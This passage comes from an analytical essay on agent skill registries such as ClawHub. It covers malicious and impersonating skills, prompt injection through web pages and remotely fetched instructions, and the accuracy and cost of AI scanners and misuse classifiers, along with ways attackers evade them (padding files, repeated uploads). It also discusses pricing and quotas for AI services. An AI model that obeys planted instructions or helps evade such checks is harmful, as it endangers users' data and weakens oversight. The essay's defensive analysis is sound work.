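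Honest skills can also do harm. A skill that can read private files and send data over the internet may leak something by mistake, or because somebody has planted misleading instructions on a web page it reads. Pandey and colleagues rated 1,306 of the skills they considered benign as highly or critically exposed to such problems, compared with 315 of those they flagged as threats. On ClawHub, the share of skills with a notable risk rose from 62% in the least downloaded group to 70% in the most downloaded, probably because widely used skills do more. A registry could therefore become riskier as its skills become more useful, even without attackers.

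### Why attackers might follow users

Preparing an attack costs about the same however many people it reaches. Suppose an attacker spends $500 on a malicious skill, one in 1,000 of a registry's users installs it, and each installation brings in $1. With 100,000 users, the attacker takes in $100 and loses $400. With a million, the attacker takes in $1,000, makes a $500 profit, and has a reason to do it again.

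In that case, each new user indirectly harms existing users by making the registry a slightly better target, which attracts attackers. Users also attract makers of useful skills in this way, but that benefits other users.

More users also attract more honest makers, however. If the numbers of users, honest makers and malicious makers all grow tenfold, the malicious share stays the same. It rises only if attackers respond to growth more strongly than honest makers do. That is possible, since the makers of game mods responded only weakly to a larger audience. But honest skills take far less work to make than mods, and their number has grown enormously.

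Older software registries give some idea of how malice and growth are related. Programmers use them to share packages, which are pieces of code that other programs can build on. JFrog's figures for three of them are:

| Registry | New packages in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Malicious packages in 2024 | Malicious packages in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 405,000 | −66% | 31,132 | 171,592 |
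| RubyGems (Ruby) | 5,100 | −71% | 190 | 785 |
| NuGet (Microsoft's .NET) | 62,000 | +6.5% | 671 | 19 |

Malicious packages multiplied on the two registries where fewer new packages appeared, and almost vanished from the one where new packages increased. Growth in new packages therefore can't be the main cause. The npm figures are consistent with attackers following users, since requests for npm packages on JFrog's own platform rose by 35.5% that year. JFrog suggests that malicious packages declined on NuGet because Microsoft got better at detecting them. If so, Microsoft's detection mattered more there than growth did.

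The npm figures in this table don't give a malicious share that can be compared with those of the skill registries. Dividing one by the other gives 42% for 2025, but some of the malicious packages were established ones that attackers had hijacked, and others may have disappeared before anybody counted them as new.

The number of malicious packages is also a poor guide to harm, because an attacker who gets into a few widely used packages can do far more damage than one who fills a registry with packages nobody wants. One npm campaign published about 80,000 packages that did nothing to users, and JFrog thinks it may have been a rehearsal. Another used eight packages to leak 83,000 passwords, keys and other secrets. A third used 25 packages and led to more than 2.5 million compromised downloads.

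### Names that look alike

Impersonation is easier where many listings have similar names. *Skills Are Not Islands* found that 58.73% of 1.43 million skills shared their name with at least one other. A user who sees two skills called "paperclip" may check which is official, but if there are already forty, most of them harmless copies, another one doesn't look odd.

Harmless copies also make a user more likely to pick a safe skill. Someone who chooses at random between one genuine skill and one fake has a 50% chance of picking the fake, compared with 2.5% if there are 39 safe copies and one fake. Similar names therefore make installations riskier only if they make users less careful or if the fake is more prominent than the safe copies. The fake Paperclip skills were that prominent, reaching number 8 on skills.sh's list of trending skills.

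Having many registries adds to the confusion, because a name that belongs to a trusted maker in one may belong to somebody else in another. As *skills registry threat models* (2026) points out, software that looks for a skill in several places needs a rule for what to do when more than one has it. Package managers had the same problem, which the security researcher Alex Birsan documented in 2021.

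### Faults that many skills share

*Skills Are Not Islands* found that about 9% of skills depended on other skills, 15% on software packages and 22% on outside services. Much of this reuse involved a few popular skills and packages, so a fault in one of them could reach many users.

Sharing code concentrates the harm in fewer years, though it doesn't necessarily raise the average risk. Suppose 1,000 skills each contain their own code for reading invoices, and each has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. About ten will have one every year. If all 1,000 use the same package, with the same 1% chance, the average is still ten a year, but none will fail in 99 years out of 100 and all of them will fail at once in the remaining year.

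The average does change if sharing a package affects how likely it is to have a fault. A package used by 1,000 skills is a more attractive target than one used by a single skill, but more people have a reason to inspect it, and one repair can fix it for everybody.

Users can't easily see what they are relying on. When a skill was connected to another skill with a known security concern, the connection was indirect, through something else the skill used, in 60% to 78% of cases, depending on the type of concern. Pandey and colleagues also found that, of the 2,871 listings that named a dependency, all but 41 had at least one with no fixed version, so the code behind a skill could change without any action by the skill's maker.

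A skill can also fetch its instructions from a website each time it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, whose skill regularly checked the site for new instructions. They warned that the site's operator could have used this to take control of all 1.5 million users, but didn't report that the operator had done so.

Assistants that run the same model also share its weaknesses. A malicious instruction that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others, because copies of a model tend to respond alike. This is an inference from how models work, since the prevalence studies counted skills and didn't measure how many assistants obeyed them. The model's provider can also protect all its users at once by training the next version to refuse such instructions.

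### When more users make a registry safer

A larger registry has more people who might notice a problem. Suppose one in 10,000 people who install a malicious skill reports it, and the registry takes half a day to remove it.

| | Quiet registry | Busy registry |
|---|---|---|
| Installations of the malicious skill per day | 100 | 10,000 |
| Average time to the first report | 100 days | 1 day |
| Installations before the first report | 10,000 | 10,000 |
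| Installations while the registry removes it | 50 | 5,000 |

The busy registry catches the malicious skill much sooner, but the attack still reaches 50% more people than in the quieter registry. Even so, the attack is less of a danger to each user. If the busy registry has 100 times as many installations overall, the average installation is safer there unless attacks are more than about 67 times as frequent.

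Users seem to report very little. The false Paperclip skills collected installations for three weeks before Zenity Labs found them, which suggests that far fewer than one in 10,000 people raised an alarm that the registry acted on. But the installation counter may have overstated the number of people, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download figures. On ClawHub, fewer than 2% of skills had a comment in June, and the site had by then stopped displaying comments, so users couldn't use them to warn each other.

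The same attacker also published two harmful packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. PyPI gained 126,000 new packages in 2025, so a large registry can catch attacks quickly. PyPI has had many years to attract outside experts who watch it, while skills.sh was only months old. The packages may also have been easier to recognise as malicious than the skills were.

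A single discovery can protect everyone who hasn't yet installed the skill. Skills.sh and GitHub removed the Paperclip family within 12 hours of Zenity Labs reporting it. ClawHub responded to the February campaigns by adding automatic checks and blocking downloads of skills that failed them. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills there between February and May, and OpenClaw banned the accounts behind them.

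Removing a malicious skill from a registry doesn't help people who already have it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that they have to delete it themselves. Removal also doesn't affect copies elsewhere. One of the eight malicious skills still available in February was clawhub1, and *Skills Are Not Islands* later found copies of it in an unrelated GitHub project. Skills can be copied freely, which lets a useful one spread to a million people but also keeps a harmful one in circulation after its registry has deleted it.

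## Can review and monitoring keep up with growth?

Automated checks can keep up with the number of skills in a registry, because an AI model can scan all of ClawHub in a few days, sometimes for about $100. Accuracy is the bigger problem, because the checks miss some malicious skills and flag so many harmless ones that people still have to review thousands of results. Model providers face the same problem on a much larger scale when they monitor conversations.

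### What the boom left on ClawHub

ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March 2026 to 65,175 on 22 June, 91 days later, according to Xiong and Zhang. Makers created 26,229 of those 65,175 listings in March. By May, new listings had fallen to a fraction of the March level, and on 14 July ClawHub had 68,096 listings in total.

Users left few signs that they had looked at what they were installing. In June, 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. Even a star is weak evidence of inspection, since it takes one click.

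Xiong and Zhang also searched the skills for evidence of twelve kinds of privileged action, such as running commands, using passwords or deleting files. Of the 64,324 skills they could read, 85.06% showed evidence of at least one, and a quarter showed four or more. Running commands and using the network were each mentioned in more than half.

This doesn't mean that 85% of skills are dangerous. The search mostly matched patterns in the text, so a web address could count as evidence of network access, and nobody had yet checked the method against human readers. The agent's settings may also prevent a skill from doing what its text describes. But most skills do enough that a careful user would want someone to read them first.

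Xiong and Zhang found that none of seven simple facts about a listing, including its downloads, stars and number of files, consistently predicted which June listings would still be there in July. Among listings from before the March cutoff, those with more downloads were less likely to remain, but in the full June group they were more likely to. Listings can disappear for many reasons besides safety, so this is only an indirect test of whether such facts could help reviewers identify the listings to worry about.

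### How far a fixed staff can stretch

Suppose ClawHub's staff have time for 1,000 thorough reviews. Those reviews would have covered 3.0% of the listings in March, 1.5% in June, and 1.2% in November, when there were more than 85,000 listings.

If staff review the most popular skills first, they can cover a much larger share of downloads than of skills. Because the top 1% of skills get about a fifth of all downloads, reviewing the top 1,000 would cover at least 23% of downloads, about 15 times as much as reviewing 1,000 at random. The table shows how long it would take to review more skills at ten minutes each.

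| Listings reviewed, most downloaded first | Share of listings | Share of downloads | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 652 | 1% | 21% | 109 hours |
| 6,518 | 10% | 47% | 1,086 hours |
| 16,294 | 25% | 64% | 2,716 hours |
| 32,588 | 50% | 81% | 5,431 hours |
| 65,175 | 100% | 100% | 10,863 hours |

Ten people each working 2,000 hours a year could review everything in under seven months, which is a lot for a free registry but not impossible.

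However, a new malicious skill starts with no downloads, so reviewers who check the most downloaded skills first may reach it only after it has become popular, as the false Paperclip skills did.

The number of reviewers a registry needs also depends on how fast new listings arrive. In March, makers added at least 846 listings a day, enough to occupy about 18 reviewers working eight hours every day. Between 22 June and 14 July, about 4,500 new listings appeared, or 206 a day, enough work for four or five reviewers. With only enough reviewers for July's workload, a registry would have ended March with a backlog of almost 20,000 listings. If it had hired enough for March, it would have had more reviewers than it needed for new listings by July, though the extra reviewers could have checked older ones.

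### What ClawHub's scanners catch

Scanners can shorten the queue by picking out the skills that people should read. ClawHub shows results from three: an AI model, a static analyser that looks for suspicious patterns in text and code, and VirusTotal. Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners' results for 61,990 listings. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446.

Reviewing the flagged listings at ten minutes each would take about 4,000 hours, or two person-years. That is less than half the time needed to read every listing, but it only helps if the scanners flag the right ones.

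To check this, two annotators read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They looked for any definite concern that deserved human review, which is much broader than malice. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent the 276 skills from which the 180 came.

Sensitivity is the share of skills deserving review that a scanner flagged. Specificity is the share of the others that it left unflagged.

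| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags the annotators agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Static analyser | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

These rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved review. The AI model found about 65 of them. The other two scanners found only four or five more, along with about 20 false alarms, and none of the three caught the remaining 37 or so.

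ClawHub's developers are more hopeful about combining scanners. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied 67,453 skills with a similar set of tools. These included SkillSpector, an AI-assisted scanner from NVIDIA, where several of the researchers work. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners look for different problems, so a registry needs several.

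Their best evidence comes from the 206 skills that ClawHub's overall review judged malicious. VirusTotal, which specialises in known malware, flagged 150 of these, while SkillSpector flagged 14. This evidence is partly circular, because the AI model that carries out the overall review sees the scanners' results first. Human review of the disputed cases has only been proposed so far.

Both sides could be right. Xiong and Zhang's annotators were looking for many kinds of concern, and their pool may have contained little malware. VirusTotal could add little to their search and still be the best tool for finding malicious files.

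The pool also excluded all skills added after 20 March and any that had changed since, because a skill's latest version in June had to match a copy from that date exactly. The pool was small, so the AI model's sensitivity within it could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 70%. If the results held for the whole registry, about 9,100 of the 37,842 skills that no scanner flagged would also deserve review.

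### What a ten-minute review leaves out

A reviewer may need only ten minutes to spot an instruction to send passwords to a stranger, but subtler problems take longer. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku television devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill worked as intended, but it could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram without clear limits on who could send them. A reviewer has to follow the code to notice this.

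About a fifth of the skills in that study came with extra files, more than four each on average. If a thorough reading takes an hour instead of ten minutes, reading the 24,148 flagged listings takes twelve person-years instead of two. Running a skill in an isolated test environment can reveal things that reading misses, but it doesn't replace reading. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that made lasting changes to the agent's configuration. None of the skills' other files mentioned the script, so the test never ran it.

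A review also goes out of date when a listing is updated, because the new version can contain anything. By June, 41.32% of ClawHub's listings had more than one version. If every maker published two updates a year, reviewing the updates alone, at ten minutes each, would occupy about eleven people. Cao and colleagues found that the number of programming skills last updated in a given month generally rose from January to May 2026, though this measure exaggerates the rise because it counts only each skill's latest update.

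Outside code can also change between updates. Pandey and colleagues found 75 listings that relied on a host an attacker might be able to take over.

Their work also shows how much reading it takes to be confident that a scanner has missed nothing. They read every file in 140 randomly chosen skills that their scanner had cleared and found no threats. Statistically, up to about 2.1% of the 5,971 cleared skills, or 125, could still contain threats. The scanner judged only 206 skills malicious, so it could have missed more than half as many as it flagged.

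People also had to check the scanner's alarms. Pandey and colleagues let the system raise a skill's threat rating automatically but required a person to approve any reduction, since a mistaken reduction could hide a real attack. Their human review covered 410 of the 6,309 listings and was still under way when they reported their results.

### Checking skills with AI

AI models can read far more skills than ten people can. In *Scan Before You Install* (2026), a model reviewed the instructions of 1,553 skills in 55 minutes, handling four at a time. At that pace, 85,000 skills would take about 50 hours. On a standard test, the same scanner caught 95.05% of the harmful skills and wrongly flagged 7.06% of the harmless ones.

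When almost all skills are harmless, even a 7% false-alarm rate produces a long review queue. Yang, Ying and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026). The table applies some of their results to a registry of 85,000 skills in which 0.3%, or 255, are malicious, again with ten minutes to check each flag.

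| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Time to check the flags | Cost of scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | 19 | 0 | 3 hours | Almost nothing |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 243 | 15,100 | 2,600 hours | $34 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 220 | 7,200 | 1,200 hours | $47,000 |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 237 | 5,300 | 930 hours | $99 |
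| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 241 | 26,100 | 4,400 hours | $43,000 |

Skill-vetter, which volunteers wrote and no registry uses yet, did best overall. With Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, it would still raise more than 20 false alarms for each malicious skill it caught. Checking the flags would take nearly half a person-year and cost far more than the scan. A more expensive model doesn't necessarily help, since GPT-5.4 cost over 400 times as much and raised about five times as many false alarms.

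Registries might get more false alarms than the table suggests. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues collected, although it wrongly blocked only 7% to 22% of the harmless skills in their test. The test left out honest skills with risky behaviour, which are common on a registry and hard to classify. On the other hand, it included some especially confusing harmless skills that earlier researchers had mistaken for malicious ones.

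Many false alarms occur because scanners flag an action without accounting for its purpose. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the company that issued it, which is the normal way to log in to such services. Other scanners treated a missing file as a sign of malice.

When the scanners that use AI let a malicious skill through, they had usually detected the malicious behaviour but either rated it as minor or concluded that it was harmless. Skill-vetter, for example, often dismissed instructions to run a harmful script from another site because the skill's own files contained no harmful code.

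Better instructions can fix some of these errors. After Yang and colleagues rewrote the instructions for skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 missed fewer attacks, and its false alarms on one set of 150 harmless skills fell from about 66 to 9. The improvement didn't always carry over to unfamiliar attacks. On a collection of 154 malicious skills they hadn't used before, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed 109 under the old instructions and 114 under the new ones.

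Results from a fixed test may also overstate a scanner's effectiveness, because real attackers can keep trying. Suppose each malicious skill has a 7% chance of getting past the scanner. An attacker who uploads 20 different versions then has a 77% chance of getting at least one through, if the results are independent. An attacker can also run an open-source scanner privately and upload only the versions that pass.

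Scanners can also fail on long files. *Scan Before You Install* left out 34 skills because their instructions were too long for its scanner. Cisco's scanner didn't detect an attack at all in 66 cases, and in 39 of those its AI model never received the instructions because they were too long. An attacker could exploit this by adding pages of harmless text, unless the registry rejects overlong files or sends them to a person for review.

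Scanning a skill several times can reveal uncertain cases, because AI scanners don't always give the same answer. In the hardest of seven collections, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of the skills across three runs, and skill-vetter on 33.3%. In the other collections, skill-vetter changed its verdict on only 2.5% to 11% of skills. Pandey and colleagues got the same verdict in 84% of 89 repeat scans. A registry could ask people to read only the skills with inconsistent verdicts, but this would miss any attack that fools the scanner every time.

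Another AI model could check the flags, though it would also make mistakes. In *SkillSecurer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether scanners had correctly identified attacks that the researchers had planted in skills. People who checked 64 of its judgments agreed with 52. That level of agreement is useful for sorting a queue, but the model had the location of each attack, which a registry's checker wouldn't have.

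Some large catalogues may not scan their skills at all. Yang and colleagues found no scanner on SkillsMP, though Pandey and colleagues note that its documentation describes automatic checks at installation. Scanning SkillsMP's 4 million skills using skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 would cost less than $5,000. At a false alarm rate of 6.3%, one person would need about 21 years to check the false alarms.

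### A billion conversations

Model providers look for misuse in conversations, such as attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Suppose a provider handles a billion conversations, and one in 100,000 is seriously harmful. An automatic classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, a much lower false-alarm rate than any of the AI skill scanners achieved. Staff spend five minutes reviewing each flag.

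| | Classifier alone | With a second AI check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 9,500 | 8,550 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | About 1,000,000 | About 20,000 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 500 | 1,450 |
| Staff time | 84,000 hours | 2,400 hours |

With the classifier alone, fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are harmful, and checking all the flagged conversations takes 42 person-years. In the second column, a model rereads each flagged conversation, clearing 98% of the false alarms and keeping 90% of the harmful conversations. This cuts the staff time to just over one person-year but almost triples the number of harmful conversations missed.

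The saving depends on the second model not repeating the first one's mistakes. If it cleared only half of the false alarms, the review would still take 21 person-years of staff time. A second check can also discard correct detections, as has happened with skill scanners. In 109 cases across the tests by Yang and colleagues, SkillSpector's AI reviewer let through a malicious skill that its rules had blocked. In 324 of AI-Infra-Guard's 412 misses, the scanner found evidence of the attack and then dismissed it during its own review.

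Having AI read everything is fairly cheap. If a conversation averages 2,000 tokens and the cost per token is about the same as in the skill-scanner test, reading a billion conversations would cost roughly $70,000 with Qwen3.6 and $7.5 million with GPT-5.4. A provider running its own model would also need chips that it might otherwise use to answer customers.

If the same share of conversations is flagged, ten times as many conversations produce ten times as many flags. A provider may be able to afford to check them because its paying customers pay for more reviewers and chips. A free registry earns nothing from another listing, so it's more likely to fall behind even though it has far fewer items to check.

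### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic relies heavily on AI for review and monitoring. The overview of its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers, built from Claude models, that check conversations in real time for particular kinds of harm. Several can run at once. The overview doesn't give the number of people who review the classifiers' decisions.

Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). A year later, it reported 11.4 million for the same months (Anthropic, 2026).

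| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 11.4 million | 17 times |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 | 11 times |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 42,000 | 42 times |

Anthropic's enforcement kept growing, but we can't tell whether it kept up with misuse without knowing how many harmful accounts it missed. The number of bans also doesn't simply track growth. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, more than in the following six months (Anthropic, 2025). The totals include people who used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so enforcing that rule differently could change the totals a lot.

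The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. Faster enforcement may have caught more innocent people, or Anthropic may have become more willing to reverse its decisions. The 42,000 successful appeals amount to 0.4% of the bans, but the share of bans that were mistaken is probably higher, because many people who lose an account by mistake likely never appeal.

Automated enforcement can still create work for people through appeals. If each appeal took ten minutes to review, the 35,000 in early 2025 would have required about six full-time reviewers, and the 398,000 a year later would have required 66. Anthropic would need fewer if it used AI to sort or decide some appeals.

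Stricter monitoring can also cost a provider sales. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). A provider therefore has some reason to monitor less strictly, though a serious incident could cost it much more than the lost sales. Violations also seem more common than in the example of a billion conversations, at least when measured by spending, but not every violation involves serious harm.

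### Government evaluators and incident reports

Governments depend partly on companies' own counts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires transparency reports in a standard format, which should make services easier to compare. Anthropic says the format doesn't always suit Claude.ai, and its report covers only the parts of the service that fall under the act. Such a report shows regulators what the company detected, but they need other evidence to estimate what the company missed.

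Evaluators who test models before release get more work when releases become more frequent, but not when the number of users alone grows, because a model needs the same tests whether a thousand people or a billion will use it. Suppose a government institute has 40 testers, and a thorough evaluation takes ten of them four weeks. The institute can complete 52 evaluations a year, which is plenty for 30 new models but only about half of what 100 would require.

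Skills add to this work because they change what an agent can do. Testing ten models with each of the 100 most popular skills would take 1,000 tests, and testing them with every pair of those skills would take 49,500. Evaluators have to choose which combinations to test, and they may not learn which ones matter until people start using them.

Bodies that collect incident reports are more exposed to growth in users. Ten people who spend half an hour on each report can read about 40,000 a year. With a billion users, they could keep up if one user in 100,000 sent a report each year, but not if one in 10,000 did. Many reports might describe the same fault, so software that grouped them could save most of the reading. The grouping would have to be reliable, because the first report of a new kind of failure may look much like reports of an old one.

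## What relieves crowding, and who pays for it?

Higher prices, usage limits and stricter admission can all relieve crowding, but each leaves somebody paying more, waiting longer or going without. A company that sells access to its own model has a reason to use these measures, because it loses business when customers slow each other down. Crowding is harder to relieve in an open registry with free listing, because nobody charges makers for the attention and review time that their new skills use.

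### Why ownership matters

Jullien and colleagues call a network effect an externality only to the extent that the platform's prices do not reflect it. An owner can also account for the effect without charging anyone, by considering everyone's delay when deciding where to send work.

*Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) models an owner that divides jobs among several language models. To each model's running cost, it adds a congestion price that includes the extra delay a new job causes for other jobs. In the best arrangement, each type of job goes wherever the total is lowest for that type.

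The service from the queue formula can handle 100 requests a second and receives 90. One more request takes 0.1 seconds and delays the others by a total of 0.9 seconds, so if a second of anyone's time is worth one cent, the request uses one cent's worth of time. On an identical service that receives 50 requests a second, it would use only 0.04 cents' worth. If the quieter service costs half a cent more per request, a user choosing for himself would stay on the busy one, because moving would save him only 0.08 cents' worth of time. An owner of both services would move the request, because that would save users 0.96 cents' worth of time in total.

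Nobody does this calculation for a free registry. In the first example, the 61st programmer cost the other 60 a total of $30 a month and paid nothing for it.

### Tolls

*The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) showed that charging people to join a queue can make it work better. In the model, people arrive at random, see how many others are waiting, and join if the finished job is worth more to them than the wait. They ignore the delay they cause to people who arrive later.

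Suppose a machine finishes one job a minute on average, and one person a minute arrives with a job worth $8.50. Each minute in the queue, including the time on the machine, costs a person $1. People will then keep joining until there are eight in the queue. Naor's formulas give these results:

| Rule | Longest queue | Total gain per minute | Users keep | Toll collector gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
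| No toll | 8 | $3.56 | $3.56 | $0 |
| Nobody may join a queue of three | 3 | $4.88 | $4.88 | $0 |
| Toll of $5 | 3 | $4.88 | $1.13 | $3.75 |
| Toll of $6.50 | 2 | $4.67 | $0.33 | $4.33 |

Limiting the queue to three people gives the highest total benefit. A $5 toll achieves this, but leaves users with less than a third of the benefit they had in the overcrowded queue. Turning people away once three are waiting produces the same total and leaves the whole gain with users.

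The same choice arises on the value curve for the $4 assistant. Raising the price to $8 cuts subscribers from 3 million to 2 million and creates a surplus of $8 million a month, all of which goes to the provider. If the provider kept the price at $4 and admitted only 2 million people, those subscribers would share the $8 million. The million left out lose nothing in either case, because the overcrowded assistant was worth only what they paid for it. Real subscribers have different tastes and budgets, so some of those left out would be worse off.

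Shorter waits don't fully compensate users for a higher price. In the model in *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026), each unit of computing costs a user the price plus the value of the time spent waiting. A higher price reduces use only if that total rises, and it then rises for everyone who stays. If people valued their time differently, those who valued it most could gain. Others gain only if the provider spends the money on something that helps them, such as more chips.

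More chips can also attract more use. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that cheaper tokens make new kinds of work worthwhile, so a service can become more efficient and still be congested. The paper reports that OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, processed 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion a week in March 2026.

Tolls are also wrong for some services. Naor noted that if a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, the best policy may be to pay people to join. This applies to a network below its critical mass.

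### Rationing for profit

A company that owns the queue may charge more than it should. In the example, the $6.50 toll brings in the most money but lowers the total gain. The toll could rise from $5 to $5.50 without changing who joins, and it would then bring in about $4.13 a minute. At $6.50, a person who finds two others in the queue no longer joins, but the extra dollar from everyone who does join exceeds the tolls lost.

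Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975), in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, found that the most profitable toll is also the best for society when everybody values waiting time equally and the seller can use a two-part tariff, such as a subscription plus a charge for each use. When people value their time differently, the most profitable toll can be too high, too low or right.

A dominant provider might also turn customers away when it has chips to spare. Suppose serving each customer costs $4, and one customer would pay $20 and another $8. Selling to both at $8 makes a profit of $8, but selling only to the first at $20 makes $16. The second customer goes without, although he would have paid twice what it cost to serve him.

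*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) analyzes a monopoly that can offer fast and slow access to an AI model on different chips. Two tiers made 26% to 66% more profit than the best single tier when the hardware cost was a large share of a request's value. When requests were worth much more than the hardware cost, one fast tier was enough. The slow tier's delays came from its hardware and from requests sharing it, so the seller didn't need to add any. But higher profit doesn't mean customers were better off, and those who would pay too little got no access.

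A high price alone doesn't show whether a provider is short of chips or overcharging its customers. Anthropic tightened its usage limits at the daily peak and loosened them when new chips arrived, which suggests a real shortage.

### Paying to go first

Providers also sell places nearer the front of the queue. Google's Gemini API has had Flex and Priority tiers since April 2026, when Loher and Harrirou (2026), in *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*, announced them. Google's *Priority inference* compares them with the other options:

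| Tier | Price | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 75% to 100% more than Standard | Seconds |
| Standard | Full price | Seconds to minutes |
| Flex | Half price | 1 to 15 minutes |
| Batch | Half price | Up to 24 hours |

When capacity is short, Google may drop Flex requests but not Priority ones. If a customer sends more Priority requests than Google can handle, Google moves the extra ones to Standard and charges the Standard price. Moving them also reduces the risk of a retry collapse, because customers don't resend a request that gets a slow answer.

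OpenAI has a similar option, which it renamed Fast mode in July 2026. According to its *Fast mode FAQ*, OpenAI may move some requests to Standard if Fast mode is running slowly and the customer's traffic is rising too quickly. OpenAI doesn't guarantee a response time for GPT-6 Astra.

Letting someone go first doesn't create any capacity. Suppose ten jobs are waiting, each takes a minute, and the last one is urgent. Moving it to the front saves its owner nine minutes and makes the other nine people wait a minute longer each. If waiting costs the urgent job's owner $5 a minute and the others 10 cents a minute each, the move saves $45 at a cost of 90 cents. But if all ten people buy priority, the order stays the same and everybody has paid extra.

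With the right prices, optional upgrades can work as well as a compulsory toll. In *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (2026), drivers can pay for a priority lane on each road. If the fee equals the delay cost that one more driver imposes on the others, drivers spread out in the best way overall. But the fee has to differ between roads, and the paper gives an example in which a uniform fee leads to a worse result.

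He and colleagues regard batch discounts and similar tiers as an approximation of such prices. A flat price per token is a poorer approximation, because two requests of the same length can cause very different delays depending on when they arrive. Google's listed prices vary by tier but not by hour, so a Standard request costs the same at quiet and peak times. Customers who can wait get a discount, while those who need a quick answer but can't afford Priority risk waiting longer behind those who pay for it.

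### Quotas

A quota leaves users with more money than a toll does, but it limits requests regardless of their value. This doesn't matter in Naor's queue, because every job is worth $8.50. If some jobs were worth $50 and others $5, a full queue would turn away both kinds.

Anthropic's weekly limits were aimed at its heaviest users, but the effect of its peak-hour restriction in spring 2026 depended on when people worked. The restriction applied from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, which is afternoon in much of Europe. A programmer in San Francisco could put off a long job until 11, while one in Paris had to wait until evening. VPN Central's *Anthropic updates Claude Code with security-guidance plugin and higher usage limits* lists only Pro and Max accounts as benefiting when the restriction ended, so companies on Team and Enterprise plans were apparently exempt.

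People with money can often get around a quota by buying credits or a larger plan, so only those who can't pay have to stop when they reach it.

### Smaller catalogues

Platforms can also limit users' choices. In *When Does a Platform Create Value by Limiting Choice?*, Casadesus-Masanell and Halaburda (2014) consider applications that become more useful when other people use the same ones. Users also like variety, so they may use too many different applications and lose some of that benefit.

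Suppose ten colleagues choose between two report-writing skills. Five prefer one skill and five prefer the other. Each person gains $3 from using their favourite, and $1 for every colleague who uses the same skill, because they can share corrections. If they all use their favourites, each gets $7, and nobody wants to switch alone, because whoever did would get only $5. If their company removes one of the skills, five people get $12 and the five who lose their favourite get $9, so everyone is better off.

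Casadesus-Masanell and Halaburda argue that limiting choice can remove outcomes that are worse for users. The argument is weaker for a skill people use alone, such as translating recipes, because it gains little from having other users. Limiting choice hurts users with unusual needs and the makers whose skills the platform leaves out.

A platform's owner may not choose the best size for its catalogue. Teh (2022), in *Platform Governance*, found that a platform may encourage too much or too little competition among sellers, depending on how it charges. An owner that charges a fixed fee per sale, for example, earns more when sales rise, and competition tends to increase sales. An owner that takes a percentage of each sale also earns more when prices rise, and competition tends to lower prices. The owner of a free registry collects neither fee but may want a large catalogue to advertise.

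Some stores for AI add-ons are open, such as ClawHub, and others are curated. Anthropic says it runs a basic automated review of each plugin before adding it to its directory, and that plugins with an "Anthropic Verified" badge have had an additional review for quality and safety. It also warns users to install plugins only from developers they trust. Most counts of malicious skills come from open registries, so we can't yet say how much safer the curated directory is.

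### What small makers lose

A listing fee would lead makers to consider the crowding they cause, but it could easily be too high. Although the 61st programmer's arrival left the marketplace about $6 a month better off, a fee of $30, the amount he cost the other programmers, would have kept him out. The right fee is about $13, the $30 harm minus the benefit to users of almost $17. A registry would have trouble estimating either the harm or the benefit.

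A fee can also pay for review. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $5. ClawHub had at least 846 new listings a day in March, so a $5 fee would have raised more than $4,200 a day, enough to have someone read each listing. Unlike a fixed staff, the review budget would grow with the number of listings.

The $5 fee would discourage makers from publishing the same skill under ten names, but it might not stop criminals. The 335 listings in the ClawHavoc campaign would have cost $1,675, which is probably little compared with the value of the passwords the criminals could steal. Hobbyists earn nothing from a free skill, so even $5 may put them off. A deposit that the registry returned after a year without problems would be easier on them, but it wouldn't pay for reviews.

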